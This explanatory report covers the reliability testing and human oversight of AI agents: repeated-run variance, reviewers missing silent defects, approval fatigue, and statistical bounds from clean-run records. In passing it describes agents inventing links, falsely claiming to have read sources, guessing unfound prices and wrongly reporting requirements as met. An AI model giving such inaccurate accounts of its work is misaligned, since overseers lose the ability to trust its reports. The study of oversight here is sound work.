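Both agents succeeded all five times on far more tasks than they would have if the tasks were equally hard, and they also failed all five times on far more. Their success therefore depended heavily on the task. Knowing which tasks an agent can do reliably is more useful to an operator than knowing only its average success rate.

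Luck still affected whether a run succeeded. In one case, two runs of the same model wrote identical text for the first 93 tokens. One then wrote "Let me search" and looked in a single file, while the other wrote "Let me check" and looked through a whole folder. Only the second run fixed the fault. Both had a temperature of zero, which in theory makes a model give the same output each time. But small differences in how computers carry out the calculations can still change the text, and each changed word affects what follows.

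### How many repeats are enough?

The number of repeats needed depends on the size of the difference the team wants to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues found that an agent's score on all 500 tasks typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points across passes. With that variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 passes for each version of the agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures assume an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. A single pass can be enough to detect a 10-point improvement.

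Each of those passes covers 500 tasks, so nine passes take 4,500 runs. A smaller set gives noisier scores. If luck affects each of the policy team's requests as much as it affected the software tasks, the standard deviation of the score on 40 requests would be about 5 points (1.5 × √(500/40)). Detecting a 10-point improvement after a change to the instructions would then take about five passes through the 40 requests, or 200 runs for each version. A 30-point improvement would probably show up in one pass, so a small set is enough for early changes with large effects. Repeating the same 40 requests does not show how the agent would do on new topics. Working out how many clean runs would justify less supervision is a separate calculation.

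Few teams will pay for 200 runs to test one change. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a technical report by an independent researcher, estimates that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 runs for each type of task. At $5 to $15 a run, one check of 50 types of task would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The report recommends a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests with too few runs to separate a real change from chance. If the policy team's hard request succeeds in 4 of 5 runs before a change to the instructions and in 5 of 5 afterwards, the log should record the result as inconclusive.

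## How well do people judge an agent they are watching?

The failure counts from the policy team's trial depend on who reviewed the runs. As they work, reviewers form an impression of the agent that affects how closely they read the next brief. Researchers have measured how such impressions change with experience and how often people find the faults in an agent's work.

### How belief in an agent changes

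People may judge an agent on a new task by how it did on the last one. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested this in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They had 240 adults work through three tasks with what looked like a single AI assistant. A script made its answers right 30% of the time on finding grammar errors, 60% on planning a day of travel and 90% on answering questions about pictures.

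Each task had ten rounds, and the order of the tasks varied between participants. In each round, a participant either answered herself or let the assistant answer. She then saw the correct answer and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the assistant was to get the next one right.

Participants carried their beliefs about the assistant from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher a participant estimated the assistant's accuracy at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was about 3 points higher in the main analysis and about 4 points higher in a simpler one, even though they had not yet seen the assistant attempt the new task. Once the analysis included the participant's own estimate from the previous task, the assistant's real accuracy on that task did not help predict their starting estimate on the next.

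Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational response. This is debatable, because a model's work on one task can be some evidence about its work on another. In this study it wasn't, because the script set the accuracy for each task separately, but participants didn't know that. Operators usually don't know how closely two types of task are related either. The policy team will see far more of its agent's writing than of its database edits, and thirty good briefs could make a reviewer comfortable with edits she has hardly looked at.

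Distrust can also carry over from one system to another. Biswas and colleagues cite experiments by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. A team whose last agent failed badly may therefore distrust a new one before it has done any work.

Within each task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction but not far enough. The researchers compared each change with Bayes' rule, which sets how much a new piece of evidence should shift a belief. They treated a person's starting belief as if it came from a number of imagined earlier answers. If the current belief is m and rests on n real or imagined answers, the rule gives:

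change in belief = (result − m) ÷ (n + 1)

The result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a reviewer believes that the agent gets 70% of references right, and is as sure of this as if she had checked ten. One wrong reference should lower her estimate by 0.7 ÷ 11, or about 6 percentage points. Participants changed their estimates by about half as much as the rule required, which in her case would be 3 points.

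Biswas and colleagues asked participants how a correct or a wrong answer would change their minds. Participants changed their minds about half as much as their predictions implied. Fewer than half of the 7,200 rounds passed the strictest quality checks on those predictions, but looser checks gave nearly the same result.

People who generally trusted automation more started with higher estimates, by about 8 points for each extra point on a five-point trust scale. People who knew more about AI also started out more optimistic. Two reviewers on the same team may therefore need different amounts of evidence to reach the same view of the agent.

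### Visible errors and unnoticed ones

Older research found that people react too strongly to a machine's errors. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) studied algorithm aversion. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary, a few visible errors can reduce trust by more than Bayes' rule would justify, so people stop using an algorithm that outperforms them. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) similarly found that people give visible failures more weight than successes.

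This older result and the slow updating in the 2026 experiment can both be true, although they seem to conflict. The experiment's main estimate combines reactions to correct and wrong answers, so wrong answers may still have counted for more. The older result also concerns whether people keep using an algorithm, while the newer one concerns their estimates of its accuracy.

Research on complacency, which Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed in 2010, describes the opposite problem. When a system works reliably, people monitor it less. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found this in interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI. One checked the system's work at first, then decided it was doing a good job and stopped. Another started checking again after an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

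An operator can overreact to errors and still become complacent, because she reacts only to the errors she sees. Suppose a reviewer on the policy team had noticed the two stalls but none of the five silent failures. She would have counted 38 good runs out of 40, or 95%, when the true count was at most 33, or 82.5%. Each brief with an invented link that she missed would have raised her trust a little, because it looked like a good one. Real operators probably form less accurate beliefs than the participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, who saw the correct answer every time.

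### Finding silent faults

Dissanayake and colleagues then ran an experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each person completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two more, it had a visible failure, meaning it failed the supplied tests and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the supplied tests but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

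Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix it, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost equally confident when they had fixed the defect.

Most of them had checked something beyond the supplied tests. The table sorts the 71 tasks by how far the checking got.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
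|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. The person checking the code has to think of something that could be wrong and choose an input for which right and wrong code give different answers.

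Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. They probably spent some of the extra time on the repair. When they dealt with the defect, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye tracking and heart measurements did not reliably predict whether someone would find a defect.

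People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful than their confidence for telling whether they had caught a defect, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on average for the one they fixed. A reviewer who feels she checked a brief less carefully than usual is probably right and has good reason to check it again.

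### How long a failure keeps people alert

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This result is tentative because only six people had a correct task in between, and tasks varied in difficulty. Over the whole experiment, people did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure.

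Showing participants their own misses may have helped more. Halfway through, they saw how their first three solutions had done on a wider set of tests. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks as often as before, but recognised the defect more often. Their average confidence hardly changed. There was no comparison group without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

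The 39% is specific to these planted defects. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task and 8% in another task. Some said the tasks felt unimportant, and people may check more carefully when their own work is at stake.

### When the agent's process looks reasonable

People usually look for hidden faults by reading the agent's trajectory, but they can miss faults when the trajectory looks sensible. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants supervised or reviewed Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its steps and screenshots.

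In the first study, one task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six runs the agent guessed a youth price that it had not found. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

The second study compared three summaries of a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its statements to screenshots, and a checklist listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The comparison is rough because each summary came with different tasks. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still get a step wrong, for example by opening the right website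 but reading the price for the wrong age group.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full record of steps and compared it with the ordinary display. People who found an error averaged 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or two more correct judgements out of 48.

Participants apparently caught no more errors with the new display. The reported averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements were the cause. They had added the ticks by hand, based on the agent's account, so a requirement got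 a tick even when the agent wrongly reported meeting it.

If the policy team asks its agent to finish each brief with a checklist, the ticks will have the same weakness. The checklist is still useful as a list of things to verify if the reviewer fills in the results herself.

### When more approvals reduce safety

Operators can also have the agent ask permission before it acts, but many harmless requests can leave the reviewer less alert when a dangerous one arrives. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting files. A program decided which actions to send to a simulated reviewer, who caught every dangerous one for a set number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action fell by 2 percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%.

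| Reviews before the simulated reviewer tires | Share of actions sent for review at the safest setting | Dangerous actions missed at that setting | Dangerous actions missed when every action went for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Suppose the policy team's agent asks permission for 60 searches and page visits, and then for four database edits. If the reviewer tires after 25 reviews, she has on average a 25% chance of noticing that an edit is wrong. If the agent asks only about the edits, she catches every wrong one, under the model's assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect.

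The percentages come from a model, not from real agents or real people. Turan chose the rate at which the reviewer tires and counted two thirds of the actions as dangerous, far more than an ordinary stream of requests would contain. Asking for fewer reviews also helps only if the team can tell which actions matter. If the program had chosen actions for review at random, each extra review would still have caught some danger in this model, and reviewing everything would have been safest.

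Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts, and warned of "approval fatigue", where people stop paying attention to what they approve. Neither this rate nor the more recent figure of 97% measures how many dangerous requests people let through.

Anthropic tested that directly. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline resembles the one Turan assumed, but it starts at about 17% instead of 100%, which means much of the problem existed before the testers had time to tire.

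The testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake could not damage their own work or systems, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when to insert the command, and testers with long sessions may have differed from the others. Anthropic used the study to support a change to its own product, an automatic check that replaces most of the requests.

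The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Simon Willison, writing about the study on his blog, agrees that confirmation fatigue is real but points out that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

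Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This may simply be because users can reject a plan as a matter of preference. Still, a plan lets the reviewer judge the proposed work as a whole before the agent does it.

### What people do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about 10 sessions. A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops.

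Anthropic interprets both increases as a change in how users supervise. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If Anthropic is right, experienced users are still supervising and may have learned when to intervene.

There are other explanations. Claude Code asked before each action by default at the time, and Anthropic acknowledges that some users may have changed the settings to suit their preferences. By mid-2026, 62% of users had used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Someone who clicks "don't ask again" once may not reconsider it for months.

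The experienced users were also an unusual group. Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, five months after the earliest of these accounts opened, so a user needed about five sessions a day to reach 750. People who use an agent that much may have been more willing to trust it from the start, and those who had bad experiences may have stopped using it. Either effect could make the figures for new and experienced users differ even if nobody changed their behaviour.

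Complacency would also raise the share of sessions without approvals. The rise in interruptions seems to be evidence against complacency, but people interrupt for many reasons. In a sample classified by a model, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves. An agent that works for longer between messages also gives people more time to interrupt it. A heading in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* calls the rise in interruptions small. It is 4 percentage points, but the rate nearly doubled.

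Anthropic's data cannot separate these explanations, because the study did not measure how many faults users missed. The two rates are also measured in different units, sessions and turns, and Anthropic does not report whether the users who stopped approving actions were the same ones who interrupted more. Planting the same faults in an agent's work for new and experienced users would distinguish the explanations better.

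Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's employees went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3 times, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. So fewer interventions can accompany better work, though the developer's employees may not be typical users.

On Anthropic's public interface, where other companies build their own agents, a person had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, which would be the hardest to check afterwards. Anthropic suggests that involvement may fall because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come from more experienced users.

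### Knowing the subject

Experience with agents may matter less than knowledge of the work. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Participants' experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how users recover when something goes wrong. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model used each transcript to rate the user's expertise in the task, from novice to expert. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a script for matching accounts had to enforce.

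Anthropic counted a session as in trouble if the transcript contained clear evidence of failure, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user. The comparisons below adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user had a software-related job.

| Outcome of sessions in trouble | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Success with firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation | 4% | 15% |
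| At least partial success | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

The ranges for experts also cover intermediate users, so most of the benefit came from a working knowledge of the subject. Across all sessions, people in software jobs achieved success backed by firm evidence 30% of the time, compared with 26% for people in other jobs.

The expertise rating overlaps with the outcome, which weakens the evidence that expertise causes recovery. The model based this rating partly on what the user asked the agent to verify and whether she corrected it, so sessions in which she caught the agent's mistakes would tend to get higher ratings. The model also rated success from the transcript, with no information about whether anybody later used the work.

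The Python experiment avoids this overlap because participants rated their own skill and the researchers knew where the defects were. However, it had only six beginners and seven advanced participants. Together, the studies are a reason to give the housing briefs to someone who knows housing policy, even if a colleague has spent far more time with the agent.

### Practices that the evidence supports

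A reviewer should choose a check that would give a different result if the work were wrong. Among the 35 silent-defect tasks in which participants produced evidence capable of revealing the defect, they fixed 26. They fixed 2 of the other 36. Some of that difference is unavoidable, since people rarely fix a defect that they have no evidence of, but rereading and rerunning were clearly poor ways to get that evidence. For a research brief, the difference might look like this:

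| Possible fault | Weak check | Diagnostic check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent invented the link | See whether the address looks plausible | Open the link |
| The agent never read the paper | Ask the agent whether it read the paper | Find the step that opened it |
| A figure covers the wrong group of people | Reread the sentence | Find the figure in the source and compare the year, place and group |
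| The agent changed the wrong record | Read the agent's summary of its edits | Compare the database before and after the run |
| The brief leaves out contrary evidence | Check that the cited sources support it | Search for a study that found the opposite |

Before running a check, the reviewer should also decide what each possible result would mean. In five tasks, participants had evidence of the defect in front of them but did not recognise it. A reviewer who writes down "rents for new tenants, 2025" before opening the source is more likely to notice that the table covers existing tenants.

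She can do the same for the whole brief by listing its requirements before reading the agent's account of its work. Otherwise she may judge the result against the agent's sensible plan instead of the brief. In the aquarium task, listing an official price for each family member as a requirement would have drawn her attention to the guessed price.

The agent should ask permission for actions that could do serious harm, which for the policy team means database edits. It can search and open public pages without asking. The team can also group several edits into one request that lists the old and new values, so that the reviewer judges the complete change once. The evidence from testers suggests keeping requests well below 50 per sitting, though Anthropic did not test whether a break restores attention.

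The team should not choose which runs to review closely based on how the reviewer feels after the last one. Confidence did not separate fixed defects from missed ones, and the alertness that followed a visible failure may have lasted for only one task. The team can choose the runs in advance, for example by drawing numbers before the week starts. It should keep separate counts for briefs and database edits, and check the relevant count before each review. Biswas and colleagues recommend showing people this kind of record for each task, but did not test whether it improves their judgement.

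The team can estimate what share of faults its reviewers catch by planting some. A colleague takes briefs that have passed a full check and adds known errors, such as an invented link or a figure from the wrong year. The reviewers check these along with ordinary briefs and find out afterwards what they missed. If they catch 6 of 10 planted faults and found 5 silent failures in the trial, there were probably about 8 (5 ÷ 0.6). Ten faults give only a rough catch rate, and the estimate will be too low if the planted faults are easier to spot than the agent's own, so the colleague should copy faults from the failure log. The colleague should also delete the altered briefs afterwards so that none reaches the database.

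## How much does a record of clean runs prove?

In the policy team's 40 counted runs, the agent made no wrong database edit. Even if the reviewers missed nothing, the runs were independent and the setup stayed the same, the team couldn't conclude that the agent never makes a wrong edit. An agent that makes one in every 50 runs on average would have about a 45% chance of making none in 40 runs.

### The rule of three

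Call the failure rate ε. One run is clean with probability 1 − ε, and N independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − ε)^N. The operator chooses a small probability δ, usually 5%, and rules out every rate that would produce a clean record less often than that. The highest rate left solves this equation:

(1 − ε)^N = δ

Solving for the failure rate gives ε = 1 − δ^(1/N). With δ = 0.05 and ten clean runs, this is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 25.9%, so an agent that fails in a quarter of its runs could plausibly have passed all ten. Solving for the number of runs gives N = ln δ ÷ ln(1 − ε), where ln is the natural logarithm. At the same δ, ruling out failure rates above 1% takes 299 clean runs.

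There is a shortcut. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε when ε is small, so the bound is about 3 ÷ N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983 in an article titled *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

| Clean runs, with no failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out (95% confidence) | Rule of three |
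|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend that surgeons reporting operations without a complication use the shortcut when they have more than 30 cases. The shortcut is useful partly because, as *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) points out, the common approximate formulas for confidence intervals don't work when nothing has gone wrong. In Iwasaki and Yoshida's (2005) version of the shortcut, if none of n patients had a bad reaction, it would still be quite possible for three of the next n to have one.

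Developers of AI agents often use much shorter records. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, describe a program that holds an agent's actions for a person's approval until the agent has earned permission to take that kind of action alone. They say a common threshold of ten clean approvals was "chosen rather than derived". They propose calculating the threshold from the failure rate the operator can tolerate, which gives 29 approvals at 10%, 59 at 5% and 149 at 2%.

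Taneja and Weber also warn that 25.9% is the highest failure rate that ten clean runs can't rule out, not the chance that the next run will fail.

### Intervals for the policy team's faults

When a trial contains some failures, the same reasoning gives a range for the failure rate, called the Clopper-Pearson interval. The upper end is the rate at which a trial would have that many failures or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the rate at which it would have that many or more only 2.5% of the time. The table shows this interval for the policy team's 40 runs, except in the last row, which uses the bound for a clean record and so puts the whole 5% at the upper end.

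| Fault | Runs affected | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented link | 4 | 10% | 2.8% to 23.7% |
| Stall at a login page | 2 | 5% | 0.6% to 16.9% |
| False claim of reading | 1 | 2.5% | 0.1% to 13.2% |
| Any of these | 7 | 17.5% | 7.3% to 32.8% |
| Wrong database edit | 0 | 0% | At most 7.2% |

Other methods give slightly different ranges. For small samples, Bhardwaj prefers the Wilson interval, which gives 4% to 23% for invented links. Either way, the team can say that the agent invents links in between a few percent and nearly a quarter of its briefs.

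The trial also doesn't firmly show that the agent is safer with edits than with links. Even if the two faults were equally common, all four affected runs would involve the same fault one time in eight.

### Failures that the trial never shows

A team can't identify a fault until it occurs. If a kind of failure affects a share r of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − r)^n. A failure that affects 5% of runs has a 64% chance of appearing in the team's 20 pilot runs, if those runs resemble ordinary work.

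| Share of runs affected | Chance of seeing it in 20 runs | In 40 runs | In 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 5% | 64% | 87% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 33% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 4% | 26% |

If an agent has several faults, a pilot will probably miss at least one. With five independent kinds of failure, each occurring in 5% of runs, the chance that 20 runs show all five is 11%. The team's list of failures will probably be incomplete even if reviewers read every pilot run closely, which is another reason to keep an "other" category.

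### Restarting the count after each failure

An operator might ask for 299 clean runs in a row and start again from zero whenever one fails. This can take very long. Let E_N be the expected number of runs needed for N clean ones in a row, and p the probability that a run is clean. To finish, the agent first needs N − 1 in a row, which takes E_(N−1) runs on average, and then one more clean run. With probability 1 − p that last run fails and everything starts over. So E_N = E_(N−1) + 1 + (1 − p) × E_N, which works out to:

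E_N = (1 − p^N) ÷ ((1 − p) × p^N)

If 99% of runs are clean, the operator should expect to need about 1,900 runs to get 299 clean ones in a row. Taneja and Weber do the same calculation for their own thresholds. An agent that fails 10% of the time needs about 202 approvals to reach 29 in a row without a failure, and one that fails 2% of the time needs about 965 to reach 149. Taneja and Weber concede that this many approvals is plausible only for frequent, low-stakes actions.

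These figures are for an agent that fails exactly as often as the operator can tolerate. A more reliable agent would need far fewer runs. One that fails once in a thousand runs would need about 350 to reach 299 clean runs in a row.

Restarting also throws away evidence, since 298 clean runs before a failure are still informative. The operator could instead allow one failure in 473 runs, which also shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. She has to choose the number of runs in advance. If she plans 299 runs and extends the trial to 473 only after seeing one failure, an agent with a true failure rate of 1% would pass about 7.6% of the time, instead of 5%.

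### The chance that the next hundred runs are clean

The bound shows which failure rates remain possible, but an operator may want to know how likely it is that the next 100 runs all go well. To calculate this, she needs a prior, a statement of how plausible each failure rate was before the first run. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After n clean runs, the chance that the next m are all clean is then:

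(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

The formula averages (1 − ε)^m over all failure rates ε, weighting each rate by (1 − ε)^n, its chance of producing the record so far. After 20 clean runs, the next run has a 95% chance of being clean, but the next 100 have only a 17% chance (21 ÷ 121) of all being clean. The agent would need about 1,900 clean runs before the next 100 had a 95% chance of all being clean.

The uniform prior assumes a 50% chance that the agent fails in more than half of its runs, but few operators would test such an agent. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to failure rates near 0% and 100%. With that prior, the chance that the next 100 runs are all clean after 20 clean ones is 41%, more than twice the chance under the uniform prior.

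Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that no prior is really neutral when a record has no failures, and recommend basing the prior on what is already known. In an example they take from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, an old X-ray contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, twelve times the old one's known risk.

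Winkler and colleagues instead start from a prior that averages 0.15%, the old agent's risk, and gives a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the average falls to 0.022% and the 95% upper limit to 0.11%. Much of that fall comes from the shape of the prior, which puts a lot of weight on rates very near zero, and a clean record moves still more weight there. If the new agent were as risky as the old one, there would still be about a 78% chance of no reactions in 167 patients, so the clean record is weak evidence that the new agent is safer.

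For an AI agent, the equivalent information would be results from other deployments. Suppose another department reports 500 runs of the same agent with no wrong edit. With a uniform prior and only its own 40 runs, the policy team's 95% upper limit is 7.0%. If it counts the other department's runs in full, the limit drops to about 0.6%. If it counts every ten of them as one of its own, because the databases and requests differ, the limit is 3.2%. The team can't tell from the data which weight is right, so it should state the weight it used and also show the result without the other department's runs.

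Reports from elsewhere have other weaknesses. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that published incident reports rarely include a count of task-hours or tool calls, so readers can't calculate incident rates from them. They also argue that a reliability claim needs measurements from the exact configuration in use. Departments whose agents worked well may be more willing to share their figures.

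Assuming a high error rate is sometimes the less cautious choice. Smith, one of Winkler's co-authors, had a newborn daughter who was the first to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%. Using an average estimate of that rate, which also drew on expert knowledge of the test, put it at 5.3%. Similarly, an operator who assumes the highest plausible false-alarm rate for a program that monitors an agent may dismiss an alarm that deserves attention.

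### Runs that succeed and fail together

All of these calculations assume that, once the failure rate is known, one run's result doesn't help predict the next. This is often false for repeated runs on similar requests. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran an agent based on a small Google model eight times on each of 128 software tasks. The agent failed all eight runs on 83 tasks, succeeded in all eight on 10, and had mixed results on only the other 35.

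Suppose the policy team's 40 runs covered only 8 topics, with 5 runs on each. If runs on the same topic have a correlation of ρ, the record is worth about as much as this number of independent runs:

40 ÷ (1 + (5 − 1) × ρ)

If runs on the same topic are uncorrelated, the bound on the rate of wrong edits stays at 7.2%. With a correlation of 0.5, the 40 runs count as about 13 independent runs, and the bound rises to 20%. If all five runs on a topic always end the same way, they count as 8, and the bound is 31%. An operator who wants to bound the failure rate on new topics should therefore give each run a different topic.

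The source of the tasks can matter in the same way. Nguyen found that tasks from the same code repository tended to succeed or fail together. One changed version of the agent succeeded in 118 of 512 runs, compared with 97 for the original. That gain of about 2.9 standard deviations is large relative to the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks. But when Nguyen treated whole repositories as the units, the p-value was 0.04, above the preset threshold of 0.025. The change probably helped on those tasks, but the evidence that it would help on other repositories is weaker.

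Correlation also weakens a second check by another agent. If an agent and its checker each miss a fault in 10% of cases, both will miss it in 1% of cases only if their misses are independent. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so the two rates can't be multiplied.

### Stopping when the results look good

An agent that fails in 10% of runs has a 35% chance of passing its first ten. If the team instead keeps running it after each failure until it gets ten clean runs in a row, the chance of reaching that streak within 40 runs is 94%. The streak looks the same in both cases, but in the second it is hardly any evidence that the agent is reliable.

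The same is true of waiting for 299 clean runs in a row. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing its first 299 runs, but it will eventually produce a streak of that length if the operator keeps running it. The 95% confidence applies only to a block of runs that she chose in advance.

A fixed number of runs avoids this problem but may waste money, because a bad agent often fails early. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets the operator check the results after every run and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. She first chooses a failure rate she would accept and a higher one she would not. After each run, she calculates how many times more likely the results so far are at the unacceptable rate than at the acceptable one. She rejects the agent if this ratio is high enough, accepts it if the ratio is low enough, and otherwise continues testing.

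Suppose the team would accept an agent that fails 2% of the time but not one that fails 10% of the time, and wants at most about a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the first or accepting the second. The team tracks a ratio, which is the probability of the results so far at a 10% failure rate divided by their probability at a 2% rate. The ratio starts at 1. Each clean run multiplies it by 0.90 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.918, and each failure multiplies it by 0.10 ÷ 0.02, or 5. The team rejects the agent if the ratio reaches 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19, and accepts it if the ratio falls to 1 ÷ 19. Acceptance therefore takes 35 clean runs in a row from the start, and each failure cancels out about 19 clean runs.

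| Failures so far | Reject if the latest failure came by run | Accept if there is no further failure by run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 35 |
| 1 | Not possible | 55 |
| 2 | 5 | 75 |
| 3 | 25 | 95 |
| 4 | 45 | 115 |

The agent invented four links in 40 runs, so the test would have rejected it by the fourth link, unless the first 35 runs were all clean. When applied to wrong edits, the test would have accepted the agent after run 35.

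A fixed-size test with the same error limits needs 89 runs and accepts up to 4 failures. The sequential test takes roughly 50 runs on average if the true failure rate is 2% and a little over 30 if it is 10%. Bhardwaj reports a 78% reduction in runs in tests of three kinds of agent task, although an earlier passage in the same report gives the reduction as about half.

Accepting the agent doesn't show that its failure rate is 2%. The error limits apply to the two rates the team named, and an agent that fails 5% of the time could easily be accepted or rejected. The test also needs independent runs, an unchanged setup and reviewers who catch the failures.

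### Choosing the best of several versions

Teams often try several prompts or models and keep the one that did best, but its result is partly luck. Suppose the policy team tests five sets of instructions with 40 runs each, and all five would produce invented links in 10% of briefs over the long run. Each set will have 4 faulty briefs on average, but the best of the five will have about 2. The team would then report a 5% rate for instructions that are no better than the other four. About a third of the time, the winner would have at most one faulty brief.

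Nguyen measured this effect in three attempts to improve the software agent. In each, several changed versions and the original ran twice on 48 tasks, and the leading version then had to prove itself on new tasks:

| Attempt | Versions tried against the original | Lead in the first test | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +6.2 points | −0.4 points |
| 2 | 2 | +1.0 points | −0.4 points |
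| 3 | 2 | +5.2 points | +4.1 points |

None of the three passed the rule that Nguyen had set in advance. Nguyen estimated that if five versions were all equal to the original, the best of them would still lead it by 2.4 points on average. In the first attempt, all five changed versions beat the original, but they were all compared with the same set of its runs. The original did worse in those runs than in either of the other two tests, which raised all five leads and made them weaker evidence of improvement.

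AI agents wrote the code, analysis and text of Nguyen's paper, and other AI agents checked them. The results of every run are public, so the paper's figures are easier to check than most.

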